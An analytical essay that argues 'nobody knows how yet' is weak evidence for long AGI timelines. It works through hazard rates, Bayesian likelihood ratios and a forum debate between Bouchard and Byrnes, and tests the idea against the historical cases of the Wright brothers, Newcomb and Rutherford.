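# Why "we don't know how to do it yet" is a poor basis for long timelines

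## The argument and its hidden premises

People who forecast technology often argue that something must be a long way off because nobody yet knows how to do it. This is the missing-method argument. Sceptics have used it about flying machines and nuclear energy, and now use it most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.

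The missing-method argument is one way to produce a timeline, which is a forecast of when a capability will arrive. A timeline is properly a probability distribution over many possible dates, though people usually quote a single year. Much of the trouble with the argument comes from forgetting the distribution.

A clear example appeared on an effective altruism forum in October 2025. The writer argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would not grow into AGI, which would require a new "paradigm". Nobody knew what that paradigm was, and "there's no telling how long it will take to be discovered". Even if someone found it soon, the writer thought it "extremely unlikely" that it would get from conception to a working AGI within seven years. The writer gave AGI "significantly less than a 0.1% chance" of arriving in that time.

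Much of the post discusses points that bear on whether LLMs will be enough, such as the weakness of AI benchmarks and the shortage of training data. Once the writer has set LLMs aside, the case for a long wait rests mostly on the two claims about their successor. One is that there is no telling how long the discovery will take. But then it could come next year, or already be in a paper that hardly anyone has read. So the case depends almost entirely on the other claim, that seven years is too short to turn the idea into a machine.

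Suppose "no telling" means an even chance that somebody already has the key idea or will have it within a year. To keep the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, the chance of then building it in the remaining six would have to be under 0.2%. If the chance of an early discovery is only one in ten, the chance of building it would still have to be under 1%. The writer argued in support that testing new ideas might take as much computing as a human brain does. By one common estimate, that is about what a top supercomputer delivers, which most researchers cannot get. But the writer also granted that estimates of the brain's computing vary a lot. This obstacle could easily slow researchers down, but it hardly seems enough to justify a figure as low as 0.2%. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also doubts that LLMs will become AGI, made much the same objection.

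### The argument in steps

Without its subject matter, the argument runs like this:

1. X needs method M.
2. Nobody has M.
3. Therefore X is far off.

In the specimen, X is AGI and M is whatever paradigm will succeed where LLMs fail. As it stands the conclusion does not follow. The first two steps describe the present and the third describes the future. Somebody could find M tomorrow and finish X by next summer, and both of the first two steps would still be true today. To close the gap the arguer needs five more premises, which people seldom state:

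- X really cannot arrive without M.
- "Nobody" covers the best-informed people in the world, and not only the speaker and the speaker's colleagues.
- If M were near, there would be signs of it.
- Finding M takes a long time.
- Turning M into X takes a long time.

Some of these premises are less obvious than they look. Each can be false even if the others are true, so the sections below test them separately.

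The argument assumes that X cannot arrive without M. The specimen makes a method for learning from little data necessary by definition, because it counts as AGI only a system that learns from as little data as a human does. But most people care about AGI because of what it would do, such as taking over human work. A reader of the post objected that a system could automate all human labour with less data efficiency than that, and the definition cannot settle whether this is true.

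"Nobody has M" is similarly vague. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that his company had a different technical approach from its rivals and some ideas he thought promising, but that he was still investigating whether they were right. Outsiders can't tell whether he has M, and by his own account he can't yet tell either. There may be no clear moment when a field goes from lacking a method to having one.

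The premise about signs determines how strongly the fact that nobody can see M coming supports a long timeline. The likelihood ratio measures that support as how much more probable the lack of visible signs is if M is distant than if M is close. If breakthroughs in a field always follow years of visible partial results, the ratio is large, and the lack of signs is good evidence that M is distant. If breakthroughs tend to come without warning, the lack of signs is about equally probable either way, so the ratio is close to one and the observation is only weak evidence about the date.

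Some people defend this premise explicitly. Patel (2025), in an essay on his own timelines, identified continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job, as the major gap in current models. He expected plenty of warning before anyone solved it, because AI companies have an incentive to release innovations quickly, so the public would see "a broken early version" first. This is the right kind of reason, but it would weaken if companies began holding back their best work.

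The last two premises concern different periods. The search for M lasts until somebody first sees how to do X, and the lead time runs from then until X is done. The argument strictly requires only one of these periods to be long enough. If turning M into X would take at least fifteen years, then X is at least fifteen years away even if somebody finds M tonight.

Evidence for a long lead time differs in kind from evidence for a long search, because people can at least partly list the work that a lead time involves, such as building equipment and running tests, but can't do this for a search. Patel's essay gives a small example of a lead time, which is training a model on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. The idea looks simple in hindsight, yet by his count two years passed between the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the release of o1, the company's first model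 trained to reason in this way. He took this as a warning that simple ideas need a lot of engineering, which seems fair. But that lead time was two years, and the missing-method argument usually requires decades.

### What "far off" commits a forecaster to

"X is far off" is a claim about how probability is spread over dates, and its strength depends on which dates it rules out. Someone who says it could mean "probably not within two years" or "almost certainly not within twenty", which is a much stronger claim.

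An event's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. If you throw a twenty-sided die once a year and wait for a one, the hazard rate is 5%. The chance of getting through two years without a one is about 90%, so "probably not within two years" is a sound forecast. The chance of getting through twenty years is only about 36%, so "almost certainly not within twenty years" would be badly wrong, even though the thrower knows no more about the result before each later throw than before the first.

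Here is what three constant hazard rates imply. Of the lower two, one would keep the chance to 5% over twenty years and the other to 0.1% over seven.

| Chance each year | Within 2 years | Within 7 years | Within 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 64% | about 14 |
| 0.26% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 5% | about 270 |
| 0.014% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% | about 4,850 |

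The bottom row shows the specimen's figure, a 0.1% chance of AGI over seven years. If the hazard rate stayed constant, the chance of AGI would take nearly five thousand years to reach 50%. The writer almost certainly did not believe that. In a later post, the writer repeated the figure and said it looked like less of an outlier beside the forecasts of AI experts and professional-grade forecasters, whose middle estimates fell after 2045.

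So the hazard rate has to stay near zero for seven years and then climb steeply. That belief is coherent and sometimes true. A country with no reactor programme has almost no chance of opening a nuclear power station next year, but it has a fairly good chance ten years after it starts building one. This is predictable because people know roughly what the work consists of and how long it takes. To justify a similarly low hazard rate for AGI, a forecaster needs to identify work that nobody can skip and whose minimum length somebody can vouch for. A forecaster who says "there's no telling how long it will take" is close to admitting that nobody can vouch for a minimum length, at least for the search.

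### Three arguments it is easy to confuse with this one

"Nobody knows how to do it" and "it cannot be done" are separate claims that need separate support, though people sometimes hear the first as the second. Physicists expect never to see a perpetual motion machine because the conservation of energy rules one out at any date, not because nobody knows how to build one. They would be just as sure if no inventor had ever tried. The specimen's writer did not claim that AGI is impossible, and accepted that researchers would eventually solve the remaining problems, barring catastrophe.

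A trend argument is also different, because the forecaster measures something that is changing and works out when it will reach the level X requires. The follow-up post contains material for one. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. The writer generously estimated that a human professional needs at most 23 years of play, which means the human learns more than 2,500 times faster. The writer said data efficiency was improving, but not nearly fast enough to close the gap within a decade.

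Readers can check the number in this argument, even if they dispute using a game-playing program from 2019 as the yardstick. If efficiency doubled every year, a 2,500-fold gap would close in about eleven years. If it doubled every two years, the gap would close in about twenty-three. Patel also reasoned from a trend when he predicted that the yearly chance of AGI would fall after 2030. The computing power behind the leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he argued that chips, electricity and money could not sustain that growth beyond the decade. Neither argument uses the premise that nobody has M.

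Another argument is that similar things took a long time. It relies on a base rate, meaning how often or how fast things of the same kind have happened before, and whether it holds depends on which past cases are chosen.

People run these together in conversation. A forecaster starts with "nobody knows how" and, when someone objects, falls back on how long earlier inventions took. That may be a good argument, but its evidence is the past durations. The forecaster has used the missing method only to choose which durations to look up.

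### A doubt about the method is not yet a date

The specimen's writer also relied on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society based in the United States. The society ran the survey for a report by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The result people often quote in this debate is that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

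News reports word the survey question differently. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said it was about scaling up LLMs, while Fortune (2025) gave the broader wording "scaling up current approaches", which also covers other present-day AI. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other physically embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of those who answered the AGI questions, not of all 475 respondents. Still, it is a large majority, and there is no reason to think it misrepresents what academic researchers believed in early 2025.

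The respondents were judging whether scaling would lead to AGI, not when AGI would arrive. Someone who thought scaling would fail but expected the missing piece by 2030 would have ticked "very unlikely", and so would someone who expected to wait a century. Fortune set the finding against statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who saw systems pointing to AGI "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought it could come as early as 2026. Although this makes the finding read like a reply about timing, it bears on timing only indirectly. Anyone whose early date depended entirely on scaling has a reason to move it later, but how far depends on how soon another method might turn up, which the 76% figure doesn't measure.

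People who share the doubt make widely spread forecasts. Patel wrote in June 2025 that there was "no obvious way" to fit continual learning into the kind of models LLMs are. That is almost exactly the specimen's premise, and he considered the same seven years. He gave a 50/50 chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does. "7 years is a long time!" he wrote, pointing out that OpenAI's first GPT model had only just come out seven years earlier. He called his probability distributions "super wide". In a comment underneath, one of the *AI 2027* writers put even odds on the same ability by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up the research by then.

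Sutskever, who thinks the field needs more research before machines can learn as people do, told Patel that such a system was 5 to 20 years away. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, who doubts that AI agents will be very useful in the near term, said AGI was about a decade away (Willison 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

These forecasters don't all define the goal the same way, so their dates are only roughly comparable. But one puts the chance at 50% by 2032, more than 500 times higher than another's estimate of less than 0.1% over nearly the same period. Different definitions alone seem unlikely to explain that gap, since both forecasters start from the same missing ability.

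Patel later made a much more modest version of the argument. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that either the models will soon learn on the job or they won't, "which means AGI is not imminent". This version still assumes that AGI requires learning on the job, but it doesn't depend on knowing how long the search will take.

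## What not knowing how says about the date

The modest version of Patel's argument requires only that some gap won't close soon. The stronger version requires that "nobody knows how" implies a wait of decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the best-known reason to doubt that it does. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. His essay was mainly a response to people who wanted to wait for a clear signal before working on AI safety. He argued that no signal would come that everyone would accept the way they accept a fire alarm.

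Part of Yudkowsky's case concerned popular articles in which heads of AI laboratories and others explained why AGI was decades away. A common reason was that they did not know how to build it with present technology. He answered that not seeing how to do something feels the same until you are very close to doing it. People in that position say "fifty years", which is sometimes right, but sometimes it takes only two. Wilbur Wright was in that position two years before his own aeroplane flew, and Enrico Fermi three years before his own reactor ran.

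Yudkowsky accepted that such breakthroughs are sometimes far off. People also said that powered flight was decades away when it was, and they happened to be right. He suspected that the best forecasters said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" the whole time.

His claim is, in effect, about a likelihood ratio. If experts are about as likely to say "I don't see how" two years before success as fifty years before, the ratio is close to one, and hearing them say it should hardly change anyone's odds between the two dates. Two famous anecdotes can't establish that, because people retell them for being striking, and a fair count would include the inventors who did see success coming. The ratio also can't stay at one right up to success, since people who are finishing a machine generally know how it works. It therefore matters how long before success they learn this, a period called the lead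 time.

### What ignorance rules out

If we assume for now that the lead time is fixed and known, at L years, then part of the missing-method argument is sound. X can arrive in less than L years only if somebody already sees how to do it. So if nobody does, X is at least L years away.

The observation doesn't change the relative odds of later dates. Suppose L is four years. If X will arrive in year 10, somebody will first see how to do it in about year 6. If X will arrive in year 50, somebody will first see how in about year 46. In both cases it is certain that nobody sees how today, so the likelihood ratio between the two dates is one. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, multiplies the old odds by that ratio, so the odds of year 10 against year 50 stay the same.

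Suppose a forecaster starts by giving each of the next fifty years a 2% chance of being the year X arrives, so the median is 25.5 years away. The forecaster then learns that nobody sees how to do X and that L is four years. That rules out years 1 to 4, and the forecaster spreads their 8% evenly over the other forty-six years. The median moves to 27.5 years. The chance of arrival in years 5 to 10 rises from 12% to 13%. The chance of arrival in the next ten years falls from 20% to 13%, but only because the first four years are ruled out.

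If L were twenty years, the same forecaster would assign no probability to the next two decades and have a median of 35.5 years. This big change comes from the size of L. The forecaster needs grounds for believing that the work takes twenty years other than the fact that nobody has started it.

Suppose the forecaster starts with a constant hazard rate of 5% a year instead of equal odds over a fixed period. The expected date, which is the probability-weighted average of all possible dates, is then twenty years away. Ruling out the first four years restarts the same process four years later, so the expected date moves to twenty-four years away. With a constant hazard rate, it always moves by exactly L, whatever the rate. The median in the fifty-year example moved by only half of L because the forecaster kept year 50 as the last possible date and spread the same total probability over fewer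 years.

Lead times vary, which makes the cutoff gradual but doesn't change much else. If half of all lead times are three years and half are nine, not knowing how to do it today rules out years 1 to 3, halves the weight on years 4 to 9 relative to later years, and leaves the relative odds of those later years unchanged.

Forecasters also risk counting the same fact twice. The starting odds in these examples are what a forecaster would believe before learning whether anybody has the method. But most people who say "probably fifty years" about AGI already know that nobody has shown how to build it, and their estimate partly reflects that. If they then add time because nobody knows how, they are counting it again.

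### When partial knowledge comes first

So far the forecaster has asked only whether anybody has the whole method. The premise about signs concerns the lack of any visible pieces, which can be much stronger evidence than not having the whole method.

Suppose that in some field, partial results such as a crude working version tend to appear ten years before success and never earlier. The forecaster with the fifty-year range, who has already ruled out years 1 to 4, looks for partial results and finds none. How much their absence matters depends on how reliably they appear before success.

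| How often partial results appear ten years ahead | Chance of arrival in years 5 to 10 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 13% | 27.5 years |
| Half the time | 7% | 29 years |
| Four times in five | 3% | 30 years |
| Always | 0% | 30.5 years |

If partial results appear four times in five when X is 5 to 10 years away, then finding none is five times as likely when X is more than ten years away. This is fairly strong evidence, and it cuts the chance of an early arrival from 13% to 3%. Yet the median hardly moves, because finding no partial results is just as likely if X arrives in year 50 as in year 11. A forecaster could infer "at least thirty years" from "no partial results" only in a field where partial results reliably appear thirty years ahead.

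People also have to recognise the partial results. Yudkowsky granted that in hindsight there were signs that flight and nuclear energy were coming, but he said that people at the time did not know which events were signs. He expected that AI researchers, too, would not know after each breakthrough how many more they needed. If he is right about that, the upper rows of the table are the realistic ones for AGI.

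Sarah Constantin, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, replied under his essay that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. When she read new papers from the top machine learning conferences, she was surprised by how much researchers could do about as often as by how little. She would not have expected that mix if unpublished work were far ahead of published work. She also thought AGI would need new theoretical breakthroughs, but she could not say how long they would take. She did confidently reject a narrower claim, that AGI would come within five to ten years using only concepts already published in 2017.

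A forecaster who thinks ideas are missing can still estimate when AGI will come, provided the estimate is spread over a range of dates. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance over the next ten to fifteen years, a further 40% to 45% over the forty-five or so after that, and a median of about 2075. The early figure is low because the field seems to lack some necessary ideas. But the essay says nobody knows how many, so the rest "could be only a couple decades around the corner". Its lowest figure for the early period, 3%, is thirty times the specimen's 0.1%, over a period at most about twice as long.

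### Why the expected wait can stay at twenty throws

In another comment under Yudkowsky's essay, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant explained why a forecast can look badly wrong just before success and still contain no error. He imagined throwing a twenty-sided die until a one comes up. The expected wait is twenty throws at the start, and it is still twenty just before the throw that produces the one. The thrower can predict this in advance but can't do anything about it. Garrabrant thought everyone should spend long enough on the example to see that nothing has gone wrong.

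Let E be the expected number of throws until success. The thrower must make at least one throw, and 19 times in 20 it fails, leaving an expected E throws still to go. So E = 1 + (19/20)E, which gives E = 20. Past throws do not affect later ones, so the expected wait is still 20 throws after any number of failures.

One reader objected that the expected value was 10.5, and that a one is more likely than not to have come up within 14 throws. The 10.5 is the average of the numbers on the faces, which is unrelated to how long it takes to throw a one. The claim about 14 throws is correct, but 14 is the median wait. The average wait is longer because a few runs are very long, with nearly 5% lasting more than 60 throws.

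If someone expects to need twenty more throws of a twenty-sided die to get a one, they are also giving the next throw a 5% chance. Getting a one on that throw wouldn't make the forecast bad. It would be a mistake, though, to take an average wait of twenty throws to mean that a one won't come up in the next few.

If the hazard rate is constant, each day without success makes the expected date a day later. If success is instead certain within fifty years and equally likely in each of them, the expected date moves only half a day later, and the hazard rate rises from 2% in the first year to 10% when ten years are left. One of the essay's readers, who claimed no knowledge of how to build AGI, had held something close to this second view, with 95% spread almost evenly over the next century and 5% on everything later. That implies about a 9.5% chance of AGI in the first ten years.

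Another reader rightly objected that people can learn more about AI by studying it, which they can't do with a die. Researchers learn from failures, so their hazard rate should change, and someone who doesn't know how many faces a die has should take a long run of failures as a sign that it has more. The example shows only that "twenty years away" can be a sound estimate a year before success. It gives no reason to think that AI research has a constant hazard rate.

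Even people known for expecting AGI early often spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. Ord advises planning for the whole range, since nobody has enough evidence to determine the date.

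### Seven years from idea to machine

Not knowing how to build AGI rules out only the dates before L, so anyone who uses it to rule out the next seven years has to show that L is at least about seven years. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, the forum post discussed above, asserted this with little argument. Steven Byrnes challenged it in the comments, and the two argued for several days. Neither expected LLMs to become AGI, so the dispute was almost entirely about the lead time of whatever comes next.

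Byrnes asked readers to imagine hearing a prediction in 2018 about a kind of AI that hardly anyone took seriously and that had only a paper or two written about it. Within seven years, people would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in it and write 40,000 papers about it. In 2018 the best experts could not build a system that passed a school science test for thirteen-year-olds, but by 2025 this one would handle doctoral qualifying exams in every field and new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes wrote that anyone would have called this prediction "extremely unlikely", yet it came true.

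Bouchard replied that the example fails whether or not LLMs lead to AGI. If they do, seven years had already passed since the first proof of concept without producing AGI, and people who expected AGI soon thought it would take another two to seven. That makes nine to fourteen years in total. If they do not, their history shows that a lot of progress can happen in seven years, which Bouchard had never denied, but not that it would be enough to reach AGI.

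This is a good objection to citing LLMs as a case of AI going from obscurity to AGI in seven years, because they didn't. But Byrnes was using them to make a weaker point, and he now separated two claims. The first was that a new kind of AI is very unlikely to go from obscure papers to AGI within seven years, with a chance of less than, say, 10%. The second was only that it is not almost certain to do so, with a chance of less than 90%. Byrnes accepted the second claim and said that Bouchard's reply supported nothing stronger, but the post's argument depended on the first.

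Bouchard conceded that the complaint was reasonable and said the reason for the strong claim was "just an intuition from observing progress in AI". Bouchard then gave an example on the other side. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks by working backwards from their errors, in 1970. Bouchard wrote that AlexNet showed what such networks could do in image recognition in 2011, forty-one years later, though AlexNet won its contest in 2012. Bouchard later added a longer gap, the seventy-three years from the first work on artificial neural networks in 1943 to the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

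Lack of funding was another reason for expecting a long wait. Bouchard thought that little money went to fundamental research outside the mainstream, so the person who had already written the key paper might well be unable to pursue the idea. Such a shortage could lengthen the lead time, but it can also end quickly once an idea shows promise, as the sums spent on LLMs after 2018 suggest.

Byrnes thought the next idea would have an easier start than LLMs did, because there is now far more computing power, better software and many more people who know how to run large training jobs. A commenter called titotal pointed out that much of this suits present-day AI and might not suit its successor. Byrnes agreed that only some of it would carry over. Bouchard accepted that general-purpose tools would help, but doubted that software designed for deep learning would be much use outside it.

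Scott Alexander (2026) made a similar case about computing power in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, appeared in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Alexander argued that most of those five years went into scaling up, which companies have now done, so any leading company willing to invest in a new idea could quickly give it enough computing power. This answers much of Bouchard's worry that ordinary researchers can't afford brain-sized experiments, but it assumes that a leading company notices the idea and that the idea runs well on the company's existing machines.

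### What LeCun and Sutton expected of their own programmes

Two days into the exchange, Bouchard offered seemingly better evidence: estimates from researchers who think they know roughly what should replace LLMs. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, published research plans in 2022.

According to Bouchard, LeCun said in a 2024 interview that reaching human-level AI by his route would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which is at least twelve years from his 2022 paper. In another 2024 interview, Sutton gave a 25% chance that people would "understand intelligence" by 2030, eight years after his own plan. Bouchard noted that it was unclear whether Sutton meant building AGI or only having the theory for it, and thought both men were stating goals more than forecasts. Sutton had said they should aim for 2030 "knowing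 that we probably won't succeed", and LeCun had told people to distrust anyone who promised AGI in ten years, himself included.

LeCun's estimate supports Bouchard's date. A decade from 2024 is 2034, so AGI would miss 2032 on LeCun's route. But this is one researcher's estimate for one route, and he gives no probability that AGI will arrive earlier. Sutton's estimate points the other way, as Byrnes quickly pointed out. If Sutton meant building AGI, his 25% within eight years is hundreds of times higher than 0.1%, and even a tenth of his estimate would be 2.5%. If he meant only the theory, his estimate applies to the search and does not cover L.

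Bouchard distrusted such numbers because past predictions about AI had been over-optimistic. Byrnes replied that someone in 1900 could have dismissed flight on the same grounds, since everyone who had predicted it would come soon had been wrong. A record of failed predictions is a good reason to lower a probability, but rarely to almost nothing, because technologies that eventually succeed can have such records too.

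### The first obscure paper or the last

Byrnes also objected to counting the LeCun estimate from 2022, when LeCun published his plan. Three years later, Bouchard still felt no urgency about it. If LeCun's programme did lead to AGI, outsiders would start to worry only when it did something impressive, and Byrnes guessed that AGI would then be zero to two years away. Bouchard found this confusing, since the post was about when AGI would arrive, not when to prepare for it.

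The next day Byrnes clarified the point. He agreed that a line of research takes much longer than seven years to get from its first obscure paper to superintelligence. But he disputed that it takes much longer than seven years from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. He added that the right idea might already be ten years old, and that people might have been developing it for years almost unnoticed. Bouchard replied, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?"

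The two sides' historical examples differ mostly because they start counting at different points. LLMs are neural networks trained by backpropagation, so Bouchard's forty-one years for image recognition and Byrnes's seven years for LLMs belong to the same line of research. If we add backpropagation, at Bouchard's date, to the milestones Alexander lists, the wait for the same product varies widely depending on which milestone we count from.

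| Start of the count | Year | Years until ChatGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| First neural networks | 1950s | about 70 |
| Multi-layer networks | 1967 | 55 |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 52 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 12 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 5 |

Nobody in 1970 could have explained how to get from backpropagation to a program that recognises photographs, let alone to ChatGPT, so most of the long waits in the table were spent searching for a method and were not lead time. The five years from the transformer to ChatGPT were closer to lead time, though few people in 2017 could have described ChatGPT either.

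A forecaster can reasonably measure the lead time L from the first obscure paper on a method or from the point when the method looks impressive, but "nobody has the method" must refer to the same starting point. Measured from the first paper, L may well be decades, but nobody can check that no such paper exists, because so many little-known research programmes are under way. Anyone can check that no rival to LLMs looks impressive yet, but L is short when measured from the point when one does. Bouchard combines the long lead time from the first starting point with the easily checked claim from the second.

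One weakness of Byrnes's guess of zero to two years is that he starts the count when a system can already use language and solve problems beyond the LLMs of the day, and by then most of the work is done almost by definition. He also suggested that a forecaster might begin at 50–50 on seven years. He defended this by saying that some things in AI take less time and others more, but that is equally true of three years or fifteen. He did not need either number to make his case. His own median for AGI was somewhat later than 2032, and he told Bouchard that he would not have bothered to reply to a figure of "<20%".

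Bouchard ended by saying that the post had never put a number on the lead time, only on AGI by 2032. The link between the two depended on whether somebody had already had the right idea, which seemed "basically unknowable". Bouchard also cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that predicting new science amounts to creating it, and concluded that guessing probabilities about it was nearly pointless. These are reasons for a wide spread of dates, and they count against a confident "not before 2032" as much as a confident "by 2032". Yet Bouchard kept to the 0.1% figure in the follow-up post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025).

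It takes a lot of pessimism to get that low. Even if an early discovery has only a one in ten chance, the chance of then building AGI in time has to be under 1%. If only one new kind of AI in ten develops as fast as LLMs did, and only one in five of those reaches AGI in the time available, that chance is still 2%.

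## Flight, nuclear energy and fusion as test cases

Yudkowsky's two examples, Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, come up often in arguments about timelines. Toby Ord used both in his book *The Precipice*, along with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic energy "moonshine". *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, accepts most of their conclusions but re-examines each story and finds it less clear than people usually make it sound. These stories bear on timing only if we know what was missing, who lacked it, and how soon the technology worked once someone had the missing piece.

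### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The evidence for Wilbur Wright's forecast is his own 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he said he had assured his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". Two years later, he said, the brothers were flying. A shorter version with the same fifty-year figure also circulates, in which Wright adds that he has distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* prints it without a source.

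Still, Wright was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and it made a good story. *Failures in technology forecasting?* suggests that he might have invented the remark, embellished it in memory, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. A commenter replied that this was all speculation, with no evidence against the usual reading.

There is some evidence that Wright's fifty-year prediction came from frustration. In May 1900 he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he had for some years been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". In the summer of 1901, the brothers' new glider produced far less lift than they had expected from the published tables. Yet that September he told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that the field had three problems (wings, power, and balance and steering) and that the first two were "already to a certain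 extent solved". Once somebody worked out the third, he said in the passage reproduced in *The Wright Brothers*, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". Although he could have believed that balance alone would take fifty years, he had a short list of what was missing and was working through it, which is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that success was two generations away.

Wright's list was slightly too short. The brothers spent that autumn testing about two hundred wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and they later had to work out how to shape a propeller. By October 1902 they had a glider they could steer reliably, and it is reasonable to count the lead time from there. Their powered machine flew about fourteen months later, on 17 December 1903. So even if Wright was right in 1901 that nobody yet knew how to fly, that ruled out flight for little more than the following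 year.

Other people knew much less than the Wrights did. John Lienhard, who studies invention at the University of Houston, read an aeronautical journal from January 1903 and found that researchers were working intensely on flight. The Wrights read the results and worked without those researchers seeing what they did.

### Newcomb's demonstration and the editors' joke

Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of his day, made a much more careful case against flight. He published it in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 and again, at greater length, in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. A Utah newspaper summarised the second article under the heading *The Prospects for Flying* and called the professor's outlook "very gloomy".

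Newcomb's main argument was that flying machines get worse at lifting themselves as they get larger. Doubling every dimension makes a machine eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Newcomb concluded in *Is the Airship Coming?* that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying a man would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force. He specified that a sheet of the metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Aluminium is almost light enough, but nowhere near stiff enough.

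The arithmetic is correct, and engineers still use it. But it shows only that a large copy of a small machine flies less well than the original. It doesn't show at what size flight becomes impossible, and Newcomb never calculated that. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could avoid the problem by changing the design instead of enlarging it, and Newcomb called this "quite true". Without stiff metal sheet, the Wrights stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced one wing above another with struts and wires. This made the structure stiff even though none of its parts was.

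By 1903 there was also good evidence against Newcomb's prediction that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-driven model weighing about 11 kilograms for more than half a mile in 1896. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides before a crash killed him that year. Newcomb did discuss Hiram Maxim, whose huge machine had lifted itself from its rails. But Maxim had not followed up his experiment, and Newcomb, whom the important news in the field had not reached, took this as a sign that nobody could solve the problem of stopping in mid-air without falling.

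Newcomb's arithmetic rested on an almost pure missing-method argument. "We want a great discovery, not a great invention," he wrote. He thought that people almost never solved a problem that had defeated their predecessors unless they first discovered "some agency" those predecessors had not conceived of. He was right that something was missing, but the Wrights supplied it without such a discovery. They used a petrol engine, wood, cloth and wire, all of which he knew about, and added control and accurate measurements of lift, neither of which he had asked for.

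One famous line of Newcomb's exists in two versions. Today in Science History, a reference website, quotes his 1903 article as saying it was "quite likely" that in the twentieth century natural forces would carry people between continents faster than any bird. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb wrote only that this was "not impossible". Either he became more cautious or the website has the wording wrong. In both versions he left room for flight by some unknown means. He ruled out flight by the means then available, and thought he had demonstrated this as completely as any physical fact could be demonstrated. The book came out in 1906, more than two years after the first flights at Kitty Hawk, but its chapter on flying machines doesn't mention them.

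The *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903 is even more famous but deserves less weight. Langley's full-sized machine had fallen into the Potomac two days earlier, and the editors mocked it as a "ridiculous fiasco", as quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years*. They supposed that evolution needs a thousand years to make a good flyer of a bird with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand for a bird with none. On that scale, mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in "one million to ten million years". News Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022) treats this as a gross underestimate of human ingenuity, since the Wrights flew 69 days later. It was, but the editors were joking and had no special knowledge of the subject. Their serious point was about the weight and strength of materials, which Newcomb also raised.

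### What Rutherford called moonshine

Reports differ on what Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Nature* reported his warning that hopes of getting power from atomic transmutation were "the merest moonshine". *Moonshine Quotes*, from Today in Science History, quotes him calling the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, has him saying that experiments had already proved such hopes to be moonshine.

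The fullest account, in *The Times* of London, shows that he was discussing a particular process. Two of his colleagues had recently built a machine that fired protons at atoms. When a proton hit a nucleus, the reaction could release far more energy than the proton carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so few protons hit, and on average the process used more energy than it released. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, calls his statement perfectly reasonable in this context and compares the process to making antimatter for fuel at CERN. He was right about protons, but according to *The Times* he also dismissed anyone who looked for power in "the transformation of the atoms", which covers every other way of doing it.

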